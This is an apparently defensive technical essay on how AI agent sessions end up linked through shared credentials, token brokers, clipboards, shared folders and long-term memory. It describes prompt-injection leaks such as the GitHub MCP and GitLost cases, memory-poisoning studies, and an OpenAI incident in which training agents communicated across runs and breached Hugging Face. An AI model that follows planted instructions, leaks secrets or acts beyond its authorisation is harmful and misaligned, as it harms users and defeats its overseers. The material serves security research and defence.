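Saved permissions also carry a risk, because GAAP identifies a file by its location. If the user allows GAAP to send annual_report.pdf to John and later replaces the file with a confidential draft of the same name, GAAP can send him the draft without new permission.

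## Credentials and services shared between sessions

CaMeL and GAAP restrict what an agent does with the text it reads. But much of what an agent can reach is outside its compartment, on other companies' servers. Those servers usually can't identify which virtual machine or container a request came from. To determine what to allow, they check a credential, which is a secret such as a password, cookie or key sent with the request.

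Sessions that share a credential are in the same compartment for everything that credential can access, even if they run on separate machines. Suppose a company runs two agents, each in its own virtual machine. One sorts bug reports from strangers about the company's public software, and the other works on its private billing program. Both have the same key to the company's code-hosting account. If a hostile bug report hijacks the first agent, that agent can't read the second machine's memory or files, but it can use the key to download the billing program.

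A key shared by two sessions links them more closely if it allows writing as well as reading. If it only allows reading, a breach of either session exposes the same data, but the sessions can't easily use the key to send each other anything. If it also allows writing, hidden instructions can spread when one agent changes a file that the other reads later. A shared key also makes a breach harder to investigate, because the service's log shows the same account for both sessions.

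### From cookies to mailboxes

Browser cookies are easy to share by accident, since every session that opens the same profile sends the same cookies. According to Parker, Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Other sites where the user is logged in don't require this confirmation, so access to them depends mainly on whether Chrome's gating function classifies them as relevant to the task.

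An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to an online service. Many keys work until someone cancels them. Developers often keep them in settings files or in environment variables, which are values that the operating system passes to programs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that in the code-hosting company's automation system, every process on the virtual machine can normally see keys stored in these places. An agent that can run commands can then read keys meant for other programs.

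OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an app access to an account without handing over the password. The app receives an access token, which often expires within hours, and usually a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. The user can approve some permissions and not others, but one permission may cover a whole mailbox. The app's maker often stores all its customers' tokens in one place.

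A service account belongs to software instead of a person, so several programs can share one for years without anyone noticing. In 2023, the intruder at Okta used a service account whose password Chrome had synced to an employee's personal Google account.

A shared mailbox can connect sessions that hold different credentials, because a session that can read it can use password-reset links sent there to get into the other sessions' accounts. A second login step helps, unless its codes arrive in the same mailbox. An agent that only needs to receive receipts can use a separate address that no important account relies on for recovery.

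### One account for public and private code

The company in the example might also use a single agent for both projects. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test of this arrangement. The researchers connected Claude 4 Opus to a test account with a public repository and several private ones, using GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets agents read and change projects on GitHub.

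The user asked the agent to look at the bug reports in the public repository. One report contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them and publicly posted private information, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, the agent's software asked the user to confirm each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow all actions.

The researchers found no fault in the code of GitHub's program, so GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. They recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and suggested a rule limiting each session to one repository. Invariant Labs makes software that enforces such rules.

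This resembles Trail of Bits' proposal to count the websites an agent has read, but would probably interrupt less work because many programming tasks involve only one repository. It would still stop a developer from having an agent change a shared library and the program that uses it in the same session.

### Anthropic's test with cloud credentials

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a task the researcher had written. The task looked like ordinary work but included a request to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

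Anthropic's model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants. Here the user had entered the request, so the defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. The result comes from one task designed to succeed, so it does not show how often agents leak keys in normal use.

An attacker who gets a key out of the compartment can still use it from another computer after the session closes, with whatever access it gives to the employee's other programs and sessions. If a hijacked agent only misuses a key that never leaves the compartment, the attacker loses access when the session ends, unless the agent has already created another way in.

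After the test, Anthropic's staff discussed the task in the company's Slack and posted its text there. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, a Salesloft product, provides an AI chatbot for corporate websites. Customers could connect it to their accounts with other services, such as Salesforce, which stores companies' customer records. Drift used OAuth tokens for these connections.

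McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's notice to clients, reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report Google's finding that the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. They then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud services.

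On August 9, the thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, which reduced the damage by keeping the thieves out of other mailboxes at the same companies.

Salesforce kept its customers' records separate, but Drift had access to the records of every customer that had connected it. The theft did not involve a flaw in Salesforce. The thieves also did not have to hijack the chatbot, so a model that resisted hidden instructions better would not have helped. Any agent service that stores tokens for many users in one place faces the same risk.

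Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Customers who relied on the notice had little reason to check which passwords were in their exported records. Salesloft also indicated at first that the theft affected only customers who used Drift with Salesforce. On August 28, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to it as potentially compromised.

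### A package server shared by test runs

Sessions can also share a service that their developer operates. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, runs that were meant to be separate were connected because they shared a credential and a package server that agents could write to.

In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, rebuilt the server and restricted the requests agents could make to it. By July 8, agents were communicating through the rebuilt server. Sessions with separate credentials can still communicate if one can leave data on a server where another can read it.

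OpenAI has since announced broader changes. It now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and an independent layer around the whole group of computers. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach. It bars high-risk runs from reaching the internet through another service, though some can use a controlled service that supplies cached pages.

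According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is also using its models to test these boundaries continuously. It monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models use tools in training or evaluations. If staff receive a severe alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the run.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate in hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it. An internal team had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, well before the main intrusion.

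These changes delayed OpenAI's work. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A smaller developer could not make all of these changes, but it could give each session its own copy of the software packages that session needs. That would use more storage but remove one shared server.

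### Keys held by a broker

A credential broker holds secrets outside the agent's compartment and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees them. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why Anthropic adopted this design for agents it runs for customers. At first, Anthropic put the agent loop, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container. An attacker only had to use hidden instructions to persuade Claude to read the credentials in its own container, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

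Anthropic considered giving the tokens fewer permissions, but this would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token, so it decided to keep the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. When Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the request. Neither the sandbox nor the agent loop sees the credential.

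The redesign also made sessions start faster, because the agent loop no longer had to wait for a container it might not need. The median delay before Claude's first output fell by roughly 60%. Most security measures in this field slow agents down. This redesign was an exception because it moved the agent loop, not because it hid the keys.

Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in Slack, uses a similar proxy. Anthropic's *Security and data* describes three possible outcomes when a sandbox sends a request:

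- If the request matches a rule for a credential, the proxy attaches the credential and sends the request on.
- If the destination is only on the list of allowed sites, the proxy sends the request without a credential.
- If the request matches neither, the proxy blocks it.

An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, one part of a site, or read-only requests. For example, the company's agent that sorts bug reports could have a rule that covers only the public repository.

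Docker, which makes widely used container software, offers a broker for sandboxes on a developer's own computer. The agent sees only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real key, but only on encrypted connections. The proxy forwards unencrypted requests without the real key, leaving in place any credentials the agent supplied itself. Hiding the user's keys does not stop an agent from using a key that an attacker gives it, as Claude did in the Cowork leak when it uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account.

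### When an agent misuses a key it cannot see

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically when something happens in a repository, show both the benefits and the limits of a broker. The agent runs in a container without secrets. A second container holds the credentials for GitHub's tools, and a third holds the key for the language model.

Programming agents need many of the tools already on the machine, so GitHub lets them read most of the machine's files and hides selected folders. This saves developers from setting everything up twice, but agents could still read a secret in a folder that nobody thought to hide.

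GitHub also recognised that an agent without secrets could still do harm, for example by flooding a project with pointless bug reports. It therefore holds the agent's changes until the agent has finished. Ordinary software then checks whether the developer allowed that kind of change, limits how many the agent can make, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web links.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security got around these protections in an attack they called GitLost. They tested a workflow that responded to public bug reports and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Hidden instructions in a bug report led the agent to post the contents of a private file in a public comment.

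In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access that the attacker lacks. The researchers did not steal any credentials. The workflow allowed comments, and there is no obvious reason why a filter that removes keys and links would also remove ordinary text from a private file.

Somebody had to give the agent in Noma's test access to other repositories, which isn't the default. According to GitHub's *Token Reference*, the token that each workflow run receives automatically can't reach other repositories' resources. Developers must set up further authentication before an agent can read other private repositories, and they can also limit its reading tools to the current repository. There can be good reasons to grant wider access, such as letting an agent answer a question about code in several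 repositories.

Like Hardy's compiler, a broker can become a confused deputy. It can check where a request is going and whether it would change anything, but it usually can't determine whether the user or a stranger's text prompted the request. In March, before the GitLost report, GitHub said it planned rules that account for whether a repository is public or private. A rule against posting private text in public places would stop this kind of leak if GitHub's software could track where the text came from.

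Brokers also hold many keys in one place, as Drift did. A broker's software is more predictable than an agent's, so it should be easier to protect, but a breach could expose every session that depends on it. Running separate brokers for unrelated customers or departments would limit the exposure, but there would be more systems to maintain.

### Tokens for one session and one task

Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do through a broker, and a short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. In Anthropic's design for Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the password store on the host, and the virtual machine receives a token that has fewer permissions and is valid for that session. If the company's two agents each had a token like this for their own repository, hijacking the first agent would no longer expose the billing program.

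GitHub's agentic workflows used to need a personal access token, a long-lived key that a developer created and stored. Since June 2026, they can instead use the token that GitHub creates automatically for each run (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). But if the organisation pays for the agent's work this way, spending limits for individual users no longer apply, because GitHub doesn't attribute the cost to a user. Companies have to set limits for a department or workflow instead.

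Some systems don't need a stored key. According to Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, Claude Tag can present a signed token that names the customer's organisation and the agent making the request. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Google checks the signature and returns its own credential. The customer then has no permanent cloud key that an agent could leak, but the cloud provider still needs to be told what the agent may do.

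The intruders were in Salesloft's development platform by June and used the tokens they stole to gain access in August. An access token that expired after an hour would have been of little use by August. But OAuth apps often also hold refresh tokens, which a thief may be able to use to keep obtaining new access tokens, so Salesloft had to revoke both kinds.

Long tasks create a similar problem for brokers, because something has to renew the agent's access while the user is asleep. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the company can refresh an expired token automatically if the customer stores the necessary details. This keeps long-lived secrets away from the agent, but they are still stored in the vault.

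Short-lived tokens help least when the agent itself is hijacked, since it can misuse a token within seconds of receiving it. Limiting each token's permissions to one task would help more, but someone has to work out what the task requires. An agent looking for the cause of a bug may not know which repositories it needs until it has read some of them. If it has to ask for access to each one, the user gets more prompts and may start approving them without reading them.

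### Separate accounts for agents

Many agents act as the person who started them. Glean, which sells workplace agents, describes two problems with this in its *Agent identity* documentation. Other systems can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, and the agent's access depends on the user's permissions rather than the task's needs. Glean also offers agents their own accounts, whose permissions an administrator sets.

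Anthropic's *Agent identity* explains that Claude Tag gives Claude its own account in each connected system when it works in a Slack channel, but has it work through the user's account in a direct message. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* recommends direct messages for tools that should never be in a channel, such as an individual's email. Claude's actions in a channel appear under its own name in the connected systems' logs, so an investigator can separate them from an employee's.

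Each Slack thread has its own sandbox, but threads in the same channel share its connections. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that private channels get separate identities while public channels share one, so a hijacked session in one public channel could use credentials that an administrator meant for another, unless Anthropic's proxy applied a further restriction.

Giving an agent its own account can also give people access they should not have, because the agent acts with its own permissions rather than the requester's. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this "authorization laundering". By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can ask Claude to do something in a channel, even without a Claude account. If Claude can read the sales database, a colleague who can't may be able to get the figures by asking for them. Companies can restrict who may use the agent,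 but that makes it less useful as a shared assistant.

Anthropic has not decided whether agents should generally have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mixture. One possible mixture would allow an action only if both the agent's account and the person asking have permission for it. This would stop the colleague from getting the sales figures through Claude, but a scheduled task would need some other rule, because nobody is asking for it when it runs.

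### Revoking access

Access is much easier to revoke if each session has its own token. The company could cancel the bug-sorting agent's access while the other agent kept working on the billing program. Cancelling a shared key would stop both agents, and possibly other programs that nobody remembered were using it, so a manager may hesitate to revoke the key on suspicion alone.

The response to the Drift theft also interrupted legitimate work. Salesforce removed Drift from its app store, and Google switched off Drift's connection to Google Workspace for all customers during the investigation.

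Revocation also could not recover the exported data or disable the passwords the thieves had found in it. Larsen and colleagues advised companies to search their Salesforce records for secrets, replace any they found, and check whether anyone had used them. Storing fewer passwords in support messages and customer records would have left less for the thieves to find.

Someone also has to notice the misuse first. The thieves deleted records of their searches in Salesforce, but other logs survived. Anthropic warns that if an agent sends out data through a connection it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Okta's intruder also used a valid account, and the company needed a customer's tip to identify the account.

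## Clipboards, shared folders and agent memory

Agent sessions with separate credentials and servers may still have to exchange data. Suppose a user keeps mail and banking in separate compartments, and a supplier emails a new bank account number. The number has to reach the banking compartment before the next payment. The user could copy it through the clipboard or save the email in a folder that both compartments share, or an agent could note the number in its memory and use it weeks later. Each of these channels, working as intended, would deliver the number even if a thief had sent the email.

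### Clipboards that several programs share

On most desktop computers, all of a user's programs share one clipboard, and any of them can usually read what the user last copied. A separate browser profile does not change this. If the user copies a password while a coding agent is running under the same account, the agent may be able to read it. Some password managers wipe the clipboard after a short time, but another program may have read the password by then.

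Virtual-machine and remote-desktop software often shares the clipboard between machines, so a user can copy text on one and paste it on the other. An agent in the virtual machine may then be able to read whatever the user copies on the host. Windows and Apple devices can also sync their clipboards with a person's other devices. Like password sync, this can copy data to a device the user did not have in mind.

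Shared clipboards have had bugs too. *CVE-2026-67305* (2026), in the database of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a memory error in the Windows version of FreeRDP, an open-source remote-desktop program. FreeRDP did not check the size of clipboard data from the remote computer, so a malicious remote computer might have been able to run code on the user's machine when the user pasted. Version 3.29.0 fixed the flaw. Action1's *CVE-2026-69518* describes a flaw in Windows' own Remote Desktop that could let an attacker in a shared session run code by sending crafted clipboard data. An official fix is available, and Action1 lists no workaround for people who have not installed it.

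These flaws matter to anyone who watches an isolated agent through remote-desktop software, because a hijacked agent machine could attack the user's computer through the shared clipboard. Turning off the shared clipboard is an easy precaution if the user only needs to watch.

### Copying text between qubes

Each virtual machine in Qubes OS has its own clipboard. To move text between machines, the user needs a separate global clipboard. Qubes OS's *How to copy and paste text* describes four steps, which would work like this for the account number:

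1. The user selects the number in the mail qube and copies it normally, for example with Ctrl+C.
2. With the same window active, the user presses Ctrl+Shift+C. This copies the number to the global clipboard, and a notification shows how many bytes it contains.
3. The user selects a window in the banking qube and presses Ctrl+Shift+V. This puts the number on that qube's clipboard and clears the global one.
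4. The user pastes the number normally, for example with Ctrl+V.

The user releases the text in the second step and chooses which qube receives it in the third, so a qube cannot take text that the user meant for another. Without this system, a password copied from one qube to another would also reach every other running qube, including the one that handles the network card.

A malicious qube can still interfere with the third step, because the Qubes desktop makes a newly opened window active by default. If the qube opens a window just before the user presses the keys, it receives the text. Users can change this setting, but the Qubes OS project has not confirmed that doing so always prevents the problem. The text also stays on the receiving qube's clipboard until the user copies something else there or restarts the qube, unless an optional service wipes it after a minute.

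Qubes OS advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones, because text from a less trusted qube might exploit a bug in the program that receives it. For example, what looks like a link could be a huge block of junk that breaks a word processor. The same danger exists when someone carries data between two computers with no network connection.

This advice is hard to follow because the supplier's number has to go from mail, which strangers can write to, into banking. Copying in the recommended direction also has a risk because it exposes whatever the user copies to the less trusted qube. The user could type a short number by hand to avoid copying hidden data, but this wouldn't protect against a false number.

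Pasting text into a request to an agent is riskier than pasting it into a word processor. Agents, including those built on CaMeL, generally trust whatever the user enters, so malicious text can do harm without exploiting a bug.

SecureDrop Workstation avoids the problem by turning off copying between its qubes by default. SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access* gives least privilege as the reason. Journalists who want to quote a source's document then need another way to get the text out.

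### Copying files and sharing folders

Qubes OS has a similar system for files. According to Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files*, the user right-clicks a file, and dom0, the machine that manages the others, displays a dialog where the user names the receiving qube. The file arrives in a folder named after the sending qube, so the user can see where it came from. The sending qube cannot overwrite the receiving qube's other files.

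The Qubes OS project argues that copying a file between qubes is safer than carrying it between two separate computers. A computer that opens a USB drive has to interpret the drive's partitions and file system, either of which could contain an attack. Qubes sends the file through shared memory instead, so the receiving qube doesn't have to interpret either one. The program that opens the file may still have a bug that a malicious picture or document can exploit.

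A shared folder takes much less effort, because the user connects it once and the agent can then use everything in it. Anthropic offers three levels of access in Claude Cowork. With read-only access, a hijacked agent could not change the account number on an invoice, but it could still leak the invoice if it had a way to send data out. With read-write access, it could do both. The third level lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, which prevents some accidents, though the agent can presumably still ruin a file's contents by writing to it.

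An agent that adds up invoices needs only to read them and save a spreadsheet. A read-only folder for the invoices and a writable one for the spreadsheet would be safer than one folder with full access, but the user would have to set them up.

A folder can also contain symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere. If software checks only that the link itself is inside the permitted folder, the agent may follow it to a file outside. Anthropic advises developers to find out where a link leads and then check that location. Anthropic also lets companies limit which folders employees can connect.

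*Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* (The Next Web, July 2026) reported that a trusted program outside a sandbox may act on a file that an agent wrote inside it. Cursor and OpenAI patched this problem in their products, while Google left two findings unpatched. Users can reduce the risk by having agents write to a folder that no other program opens automatically.

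### How memory carries text between sessions

A language model does not remember earlier sessions by itself, so the software around it saves information and adds it to later requests. This can include notes about the user, instruction files in a project folder and the saved state of a scheduled agent. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction in any of these places loads again each time the agent starts. It expects developers to increasingly need classifiers to check this material at the start of a session.

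Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory with two equations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, and *τ*ₜ is the record of that session, including everything the agent read. The operation *U* updates the memory, for example by extracting facts or merging notes. For each new user request *x*ₜ, the operation *ρ* selects relevant memories *c*ₜ, which the software adds to the request. A stranger's email therefore enters memory as part of *τ* and can return as part of *c*, next to the user's own words.

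Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward an invoice. An agent without memory that follows it may leak that one invoice, but an agent with memory may also save the instruction as a preference and forward every later invoice, even after the user has deleted the email.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

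- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
- Its standing instructions tell it to save anything relevant, and it decides what qualifies.
- The software summarises a long session to save space, which is called compaction, and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

Skills can do particularly lasting harm because they tell the agent what to do. An agent that revises its own skills may treat finishing a task without an error as evidence that every step was correct, including one that an attacker added.

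The clipboard, shared folders and memory differ in how much a person has to do with each transfer.

| | Clipboard | Shared folder | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of flow | From the program where the user copies to the one where they paste, and often to others | Into the compartment, and back out if the agent can write | From earlier sessions to later ones |
| Who approves | The user, for each item; in Qubes, with two separate actions | The user, once for the whole folder | Usually nobody, because the agent or its software decides what to save |
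| Check on content | Usually none | Usually only on file locations and permissions | Usually none |

### How often planted memories work

MINJA, an attack presented in 2025, got malicious entries into agents' memories more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded 70% of the time. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), these results came from idealised conditions. The attacker also had to be able to send requests to the agent, which is unlikely with a personal assistant.

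Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied attackers who could only send an email or a calendar invitation. They gave agents the memory of a simulated working week, added a planted message and later made an ordinary request. In one example, the message gave a false new address for a colleague, and the agent later sent mail meant for the colleague to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted wrongly in about 60% of tests.

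ExpeL, which stores examples of past tasks instead of facts, was the least vulnerable of the five systems. Torres and colleagues suggest that it treats memories as examples rather than authoritative facts. But ExpeL followed ordinary prompt injections 92% of the time, far more often than the others, so it would be a poor choice for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

Agents that save and load memories freely are easier to poison. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model for both. OpenClaw stored a planted instruction in 34% of cases on average, and the stored entry later influenced it in 17% of those. For Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives overall success rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more and automatically loads its memory at the start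 of each session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it chooses to.

Work by Yang and colleagues suggests how long the effect lasts. They added a hostile instruction to a single tool result and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Depending on the memory system, the instruction influenced at least one later task in 15–46% of these series. When another model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, the range rose to 30–71%.

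Storing an instruction did not guarantee that the agent would see it again. The memory system Graphiti stored almost all the original instructions but retrieved them for only a third of later tasks. Sometimes an instruction also spread, because an agent that had obeyed it saved a record of doing so. Deleting the first bad entry would then leave another.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction influenced at most 5% of later tasks, and none with the system Letta. But with another system, Memora, it still influenced at least one task in 45% of the task series. Tests on an almost empty memory may therefore overstate how often an attack affects an established user's agent, but even one wrong payment can cause harm.

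### Screening what goes into memory

Detectors made for prompt injection miss many of these attacks, because a false fact can look like an ordinary one. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best, PromptArmor, found 68% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It detected 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that resembled normal content. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks helped little. In tests by Torres and colleagues, PromptArmor detected 85% of attacks worded as commands but only 6% of those worded politely or as plain facts.

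Torres and colleagues propose checking memories both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them. Their system, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for saving. At the middle level, a model gives each proposed memory four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary software combines them:

usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *k*(1 − *o*)

Here *u* is how useful the memory may be, *r* is how reliable it seems, *k* is the risk of that kind of memory, and *o* is how trustworthy its origin is. AM-Sentry saves the memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a *k* of 1 and an untrusted sender has an *o* of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted sender scores 0.8 for vulnerability and AM-Sentry rejects it. Contact details have a *k* of only 0.1, which seems too low because a false address can redirect a user's mail. With the model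 Gemini 2.5 Flash, this level still let through 70–84% of the planted messages.

The strictest level uses seven scores, and a second model checks whether the message has manipulated the first. This level admitted about 15% of planted messages with three of the models, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval reduced the overall attack success rate to below 12% for the three models and to 20% for Llama, and made the agents only slightly less useful. However, Torres and colleagues chose the formulas' weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

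Thresholds are hard to set in other systems too. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports tests on agents that handle health records. In those tests, a filter could block every entry or miss subtle attacks, depending on how much trust it required.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four defences affected an agent's accuracy and token use when nobody was attacking. The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, and Bhowmik ran each test three times. No defence noticeably reduced accuracy, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together increased token use by 4.5%.

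One of the defences asked a model whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved. It withheld at least one memory for 15% of the questions, and a later review of 50 such decisions found only 2 justified. The agent could usually answer without the withheld memories, but withholding the supplier's real account number would stop a payment. Another defence blocked text that did not come from the user. It had no downside in this test because the software treated every line of the conversations as the user's.

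### Labelling where a memory came from

An agent's software can record who provided the content instead of judging the content itself. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this with six current models in a simulated office where suppliers sometimes emailed genuine new account details. Motwani ran each model through 60 sessions and repeated them with different material until the model had faced 150 planted items.

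Without a defence, the planted items caused a wrong action in 2–93% of cases, depending on the model. Much of the difference came from which items the models saved. Llama 4 Maverick saved every planted item, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved about 6%, but Haiku also failed to save most of the genuine account numbers.

Motwani then labelled each memory as trusted or untrusted and showed the labels to the models. Attack success fell to 0–1% for four models but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. In a third test, the software also enforced the labels by preventing untrusted memories from starting actions and requiring the user's confirmation before the agent used an untrusted value. No attack then succeeded on five of the models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten, had confirmed a planted value.

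With no attacker present and no enforcement, the agents completed between 89% and 100% of requests correctly without involving the user, depending on the model. Enforcement reduced this to 86% for every model. The user had to confirm or supply each outside fact only once, because the software then treated it as the user's own. The number of interruptions therefore depended on how many new outside facts the agent needed, not how often it used them. A company that pays the same twenty suppliers every month would soon get few questions.

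When labels were not enforced, the careful models were more annoying to use because they completed only 70–75% of requests without involving the user. The software sometimes merged the user's answer with an older untrusted note and labelled the result untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate solved this.

Labels also made it easier to clean up after an attack. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents, the software could remove every memory that came from them. Without labels, at least two-thirds of the saved planted items remained. But the labels covered everything an agent noted in a session after reading a document, so a clean-up could also remove genuine facts. Motwani did not measure this loss.

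The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence. The simulated user also knew the right answer whenever a model asked. A real user might look up the supplier's account number in the same fraudulent email that the agent had refused to trust.

### Summaries in the user's place

Compaction can also remove the distinction between the user's words and a stranger's within a single session. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and each time the software inserted the summary as a user message. Project instruction files that an agent can edit may also appear as user messages in the next session.

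This undermines defences such as Progent, which base their rules on the user's request. Fei and colleagues had Progent write new rules for each request, because agents completed only 12% of later tasks under the first request's rules, compared with 68% under new ones. In one test, the user had specified an account for the rent, but an attacker's notice gave a different one. After compaction, the new rules allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When the same models read only the user's own words, their rules never allowed the payment.

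Better summaries would not fully solve this. The summarising models often marked hidden instructions as suspicious but rarely did so with false data. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only text,

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

Here *p*_L and *p*_A are the probabilities that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record and from an attacker's record. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If an attacker can write notices that look exactly like real ones, the system will accept values from both equally often.

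Their solution authenticates each user message when it arrives and carries it through compaction word for word. The model that writes the rules sees only these messages, while the agent can still read the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent isn't allowed to act until the problem is resolved. No attack succeeded in 40 test runs, and the design also resisted eight attacks that Fei and colleagues adapted to it. An attacker may still be able to stop the agent from working.

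When the user pastes text, the design treats it as the user's own. If the user copies the supplier's supposed new account number from a fraudulent email into a request, the rules will allow the payment. Before pasting it, the user should call the supplier on a phone number from an earlier invoice.

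## Predicting how far a breach spreads

Every mailbox, folder or memory that sessions share can add to the damage from one hijacked session. To compare arrangements before anything goes wrong, a user or company can estimate the expected damage, meaning the average loss if the same situation occurred many times:

*D* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ × *r*ᵢⱼ × *v*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance that an attacker directly breaches compartment *i*, *r*ᵢⱼ is the chance that this breach reaches compartment *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the value of what *j* holds. A breach always reaches the compartment where it starts, so *r*ᵢᵢ = 1. The sums cover every starting compartment *i* and every compartment *j* that the breach could reach from there.

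Anthropic says failures have become rarer but potentially more damaging. In May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, access that Anthropic would have ruled out a year earlier. In the formula, if *p* halves while the value within reach triples, expected damage rises by half.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A user has research notes worth 1 point, code worth 20, mail worth 30 and a bank account worth 49. An agent does research on the web, where strangers can hide instructions, and someone has a 5% chance of hijacking its session. Nobody can breach the other compartments directly.

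| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected damage |
|---|---|---:|
| One session for everything | 0.05 × (1 + 20 + 30 + 49) | 5 |
| Perfect separation | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Separation with a 1% chance of reaching each other compartment | 0.05 × (1 + 0.01 × 99) | about 0.10 |
| Perfect separation, but with a code token left in the research session | 0.05 × (1 + 20) | 1.05 |
| Perfect separation, but with a mail login that can reset the other passwords | 0.05 × (1 + 30 + 20 + 49) | 5 |

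In a shared session, a breach reaches everything, so the user has a 5% chance of losing all 100 points. With perfect separation, a breach is no less likely, but it puts only the notes at risk.

If each boundary has a 1% chance of failing, the expected damage also includes 1% of the other 99 points. This nearly doubles the damage expected under perfect separation, but the total is still only about a fiftieth of the damage in a shared session.

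A forgotten code token makes *r* equal to 1 for the code, however good the boundary is. The mail login is worse because password resets make *r* equal to 1 for everything, so separating the compartments then achieves nothing.

The formula can also help the user decide what to fix first. Suppose the research session has the code token and each boundary has a 1% chance of failing, so the expected damage is 1.09. Making each boundary fail a tenth as often would reduce that by about 0.04, while removing the token would reduce it by 0.99. With the other values unchanged, improving the boundaries would help more than removing the token only if each boundary had more than about a 22% chance of failing.

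### Estimating what a breach can reach

Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a graph, with an arrow from one source to another if the first may access or influence the second. To find what a hijacked research session can reach, one follows the arrows from it, then the arrows from each place they lead to. Saltzer and Schroeder's check on O'Hara works the same way.

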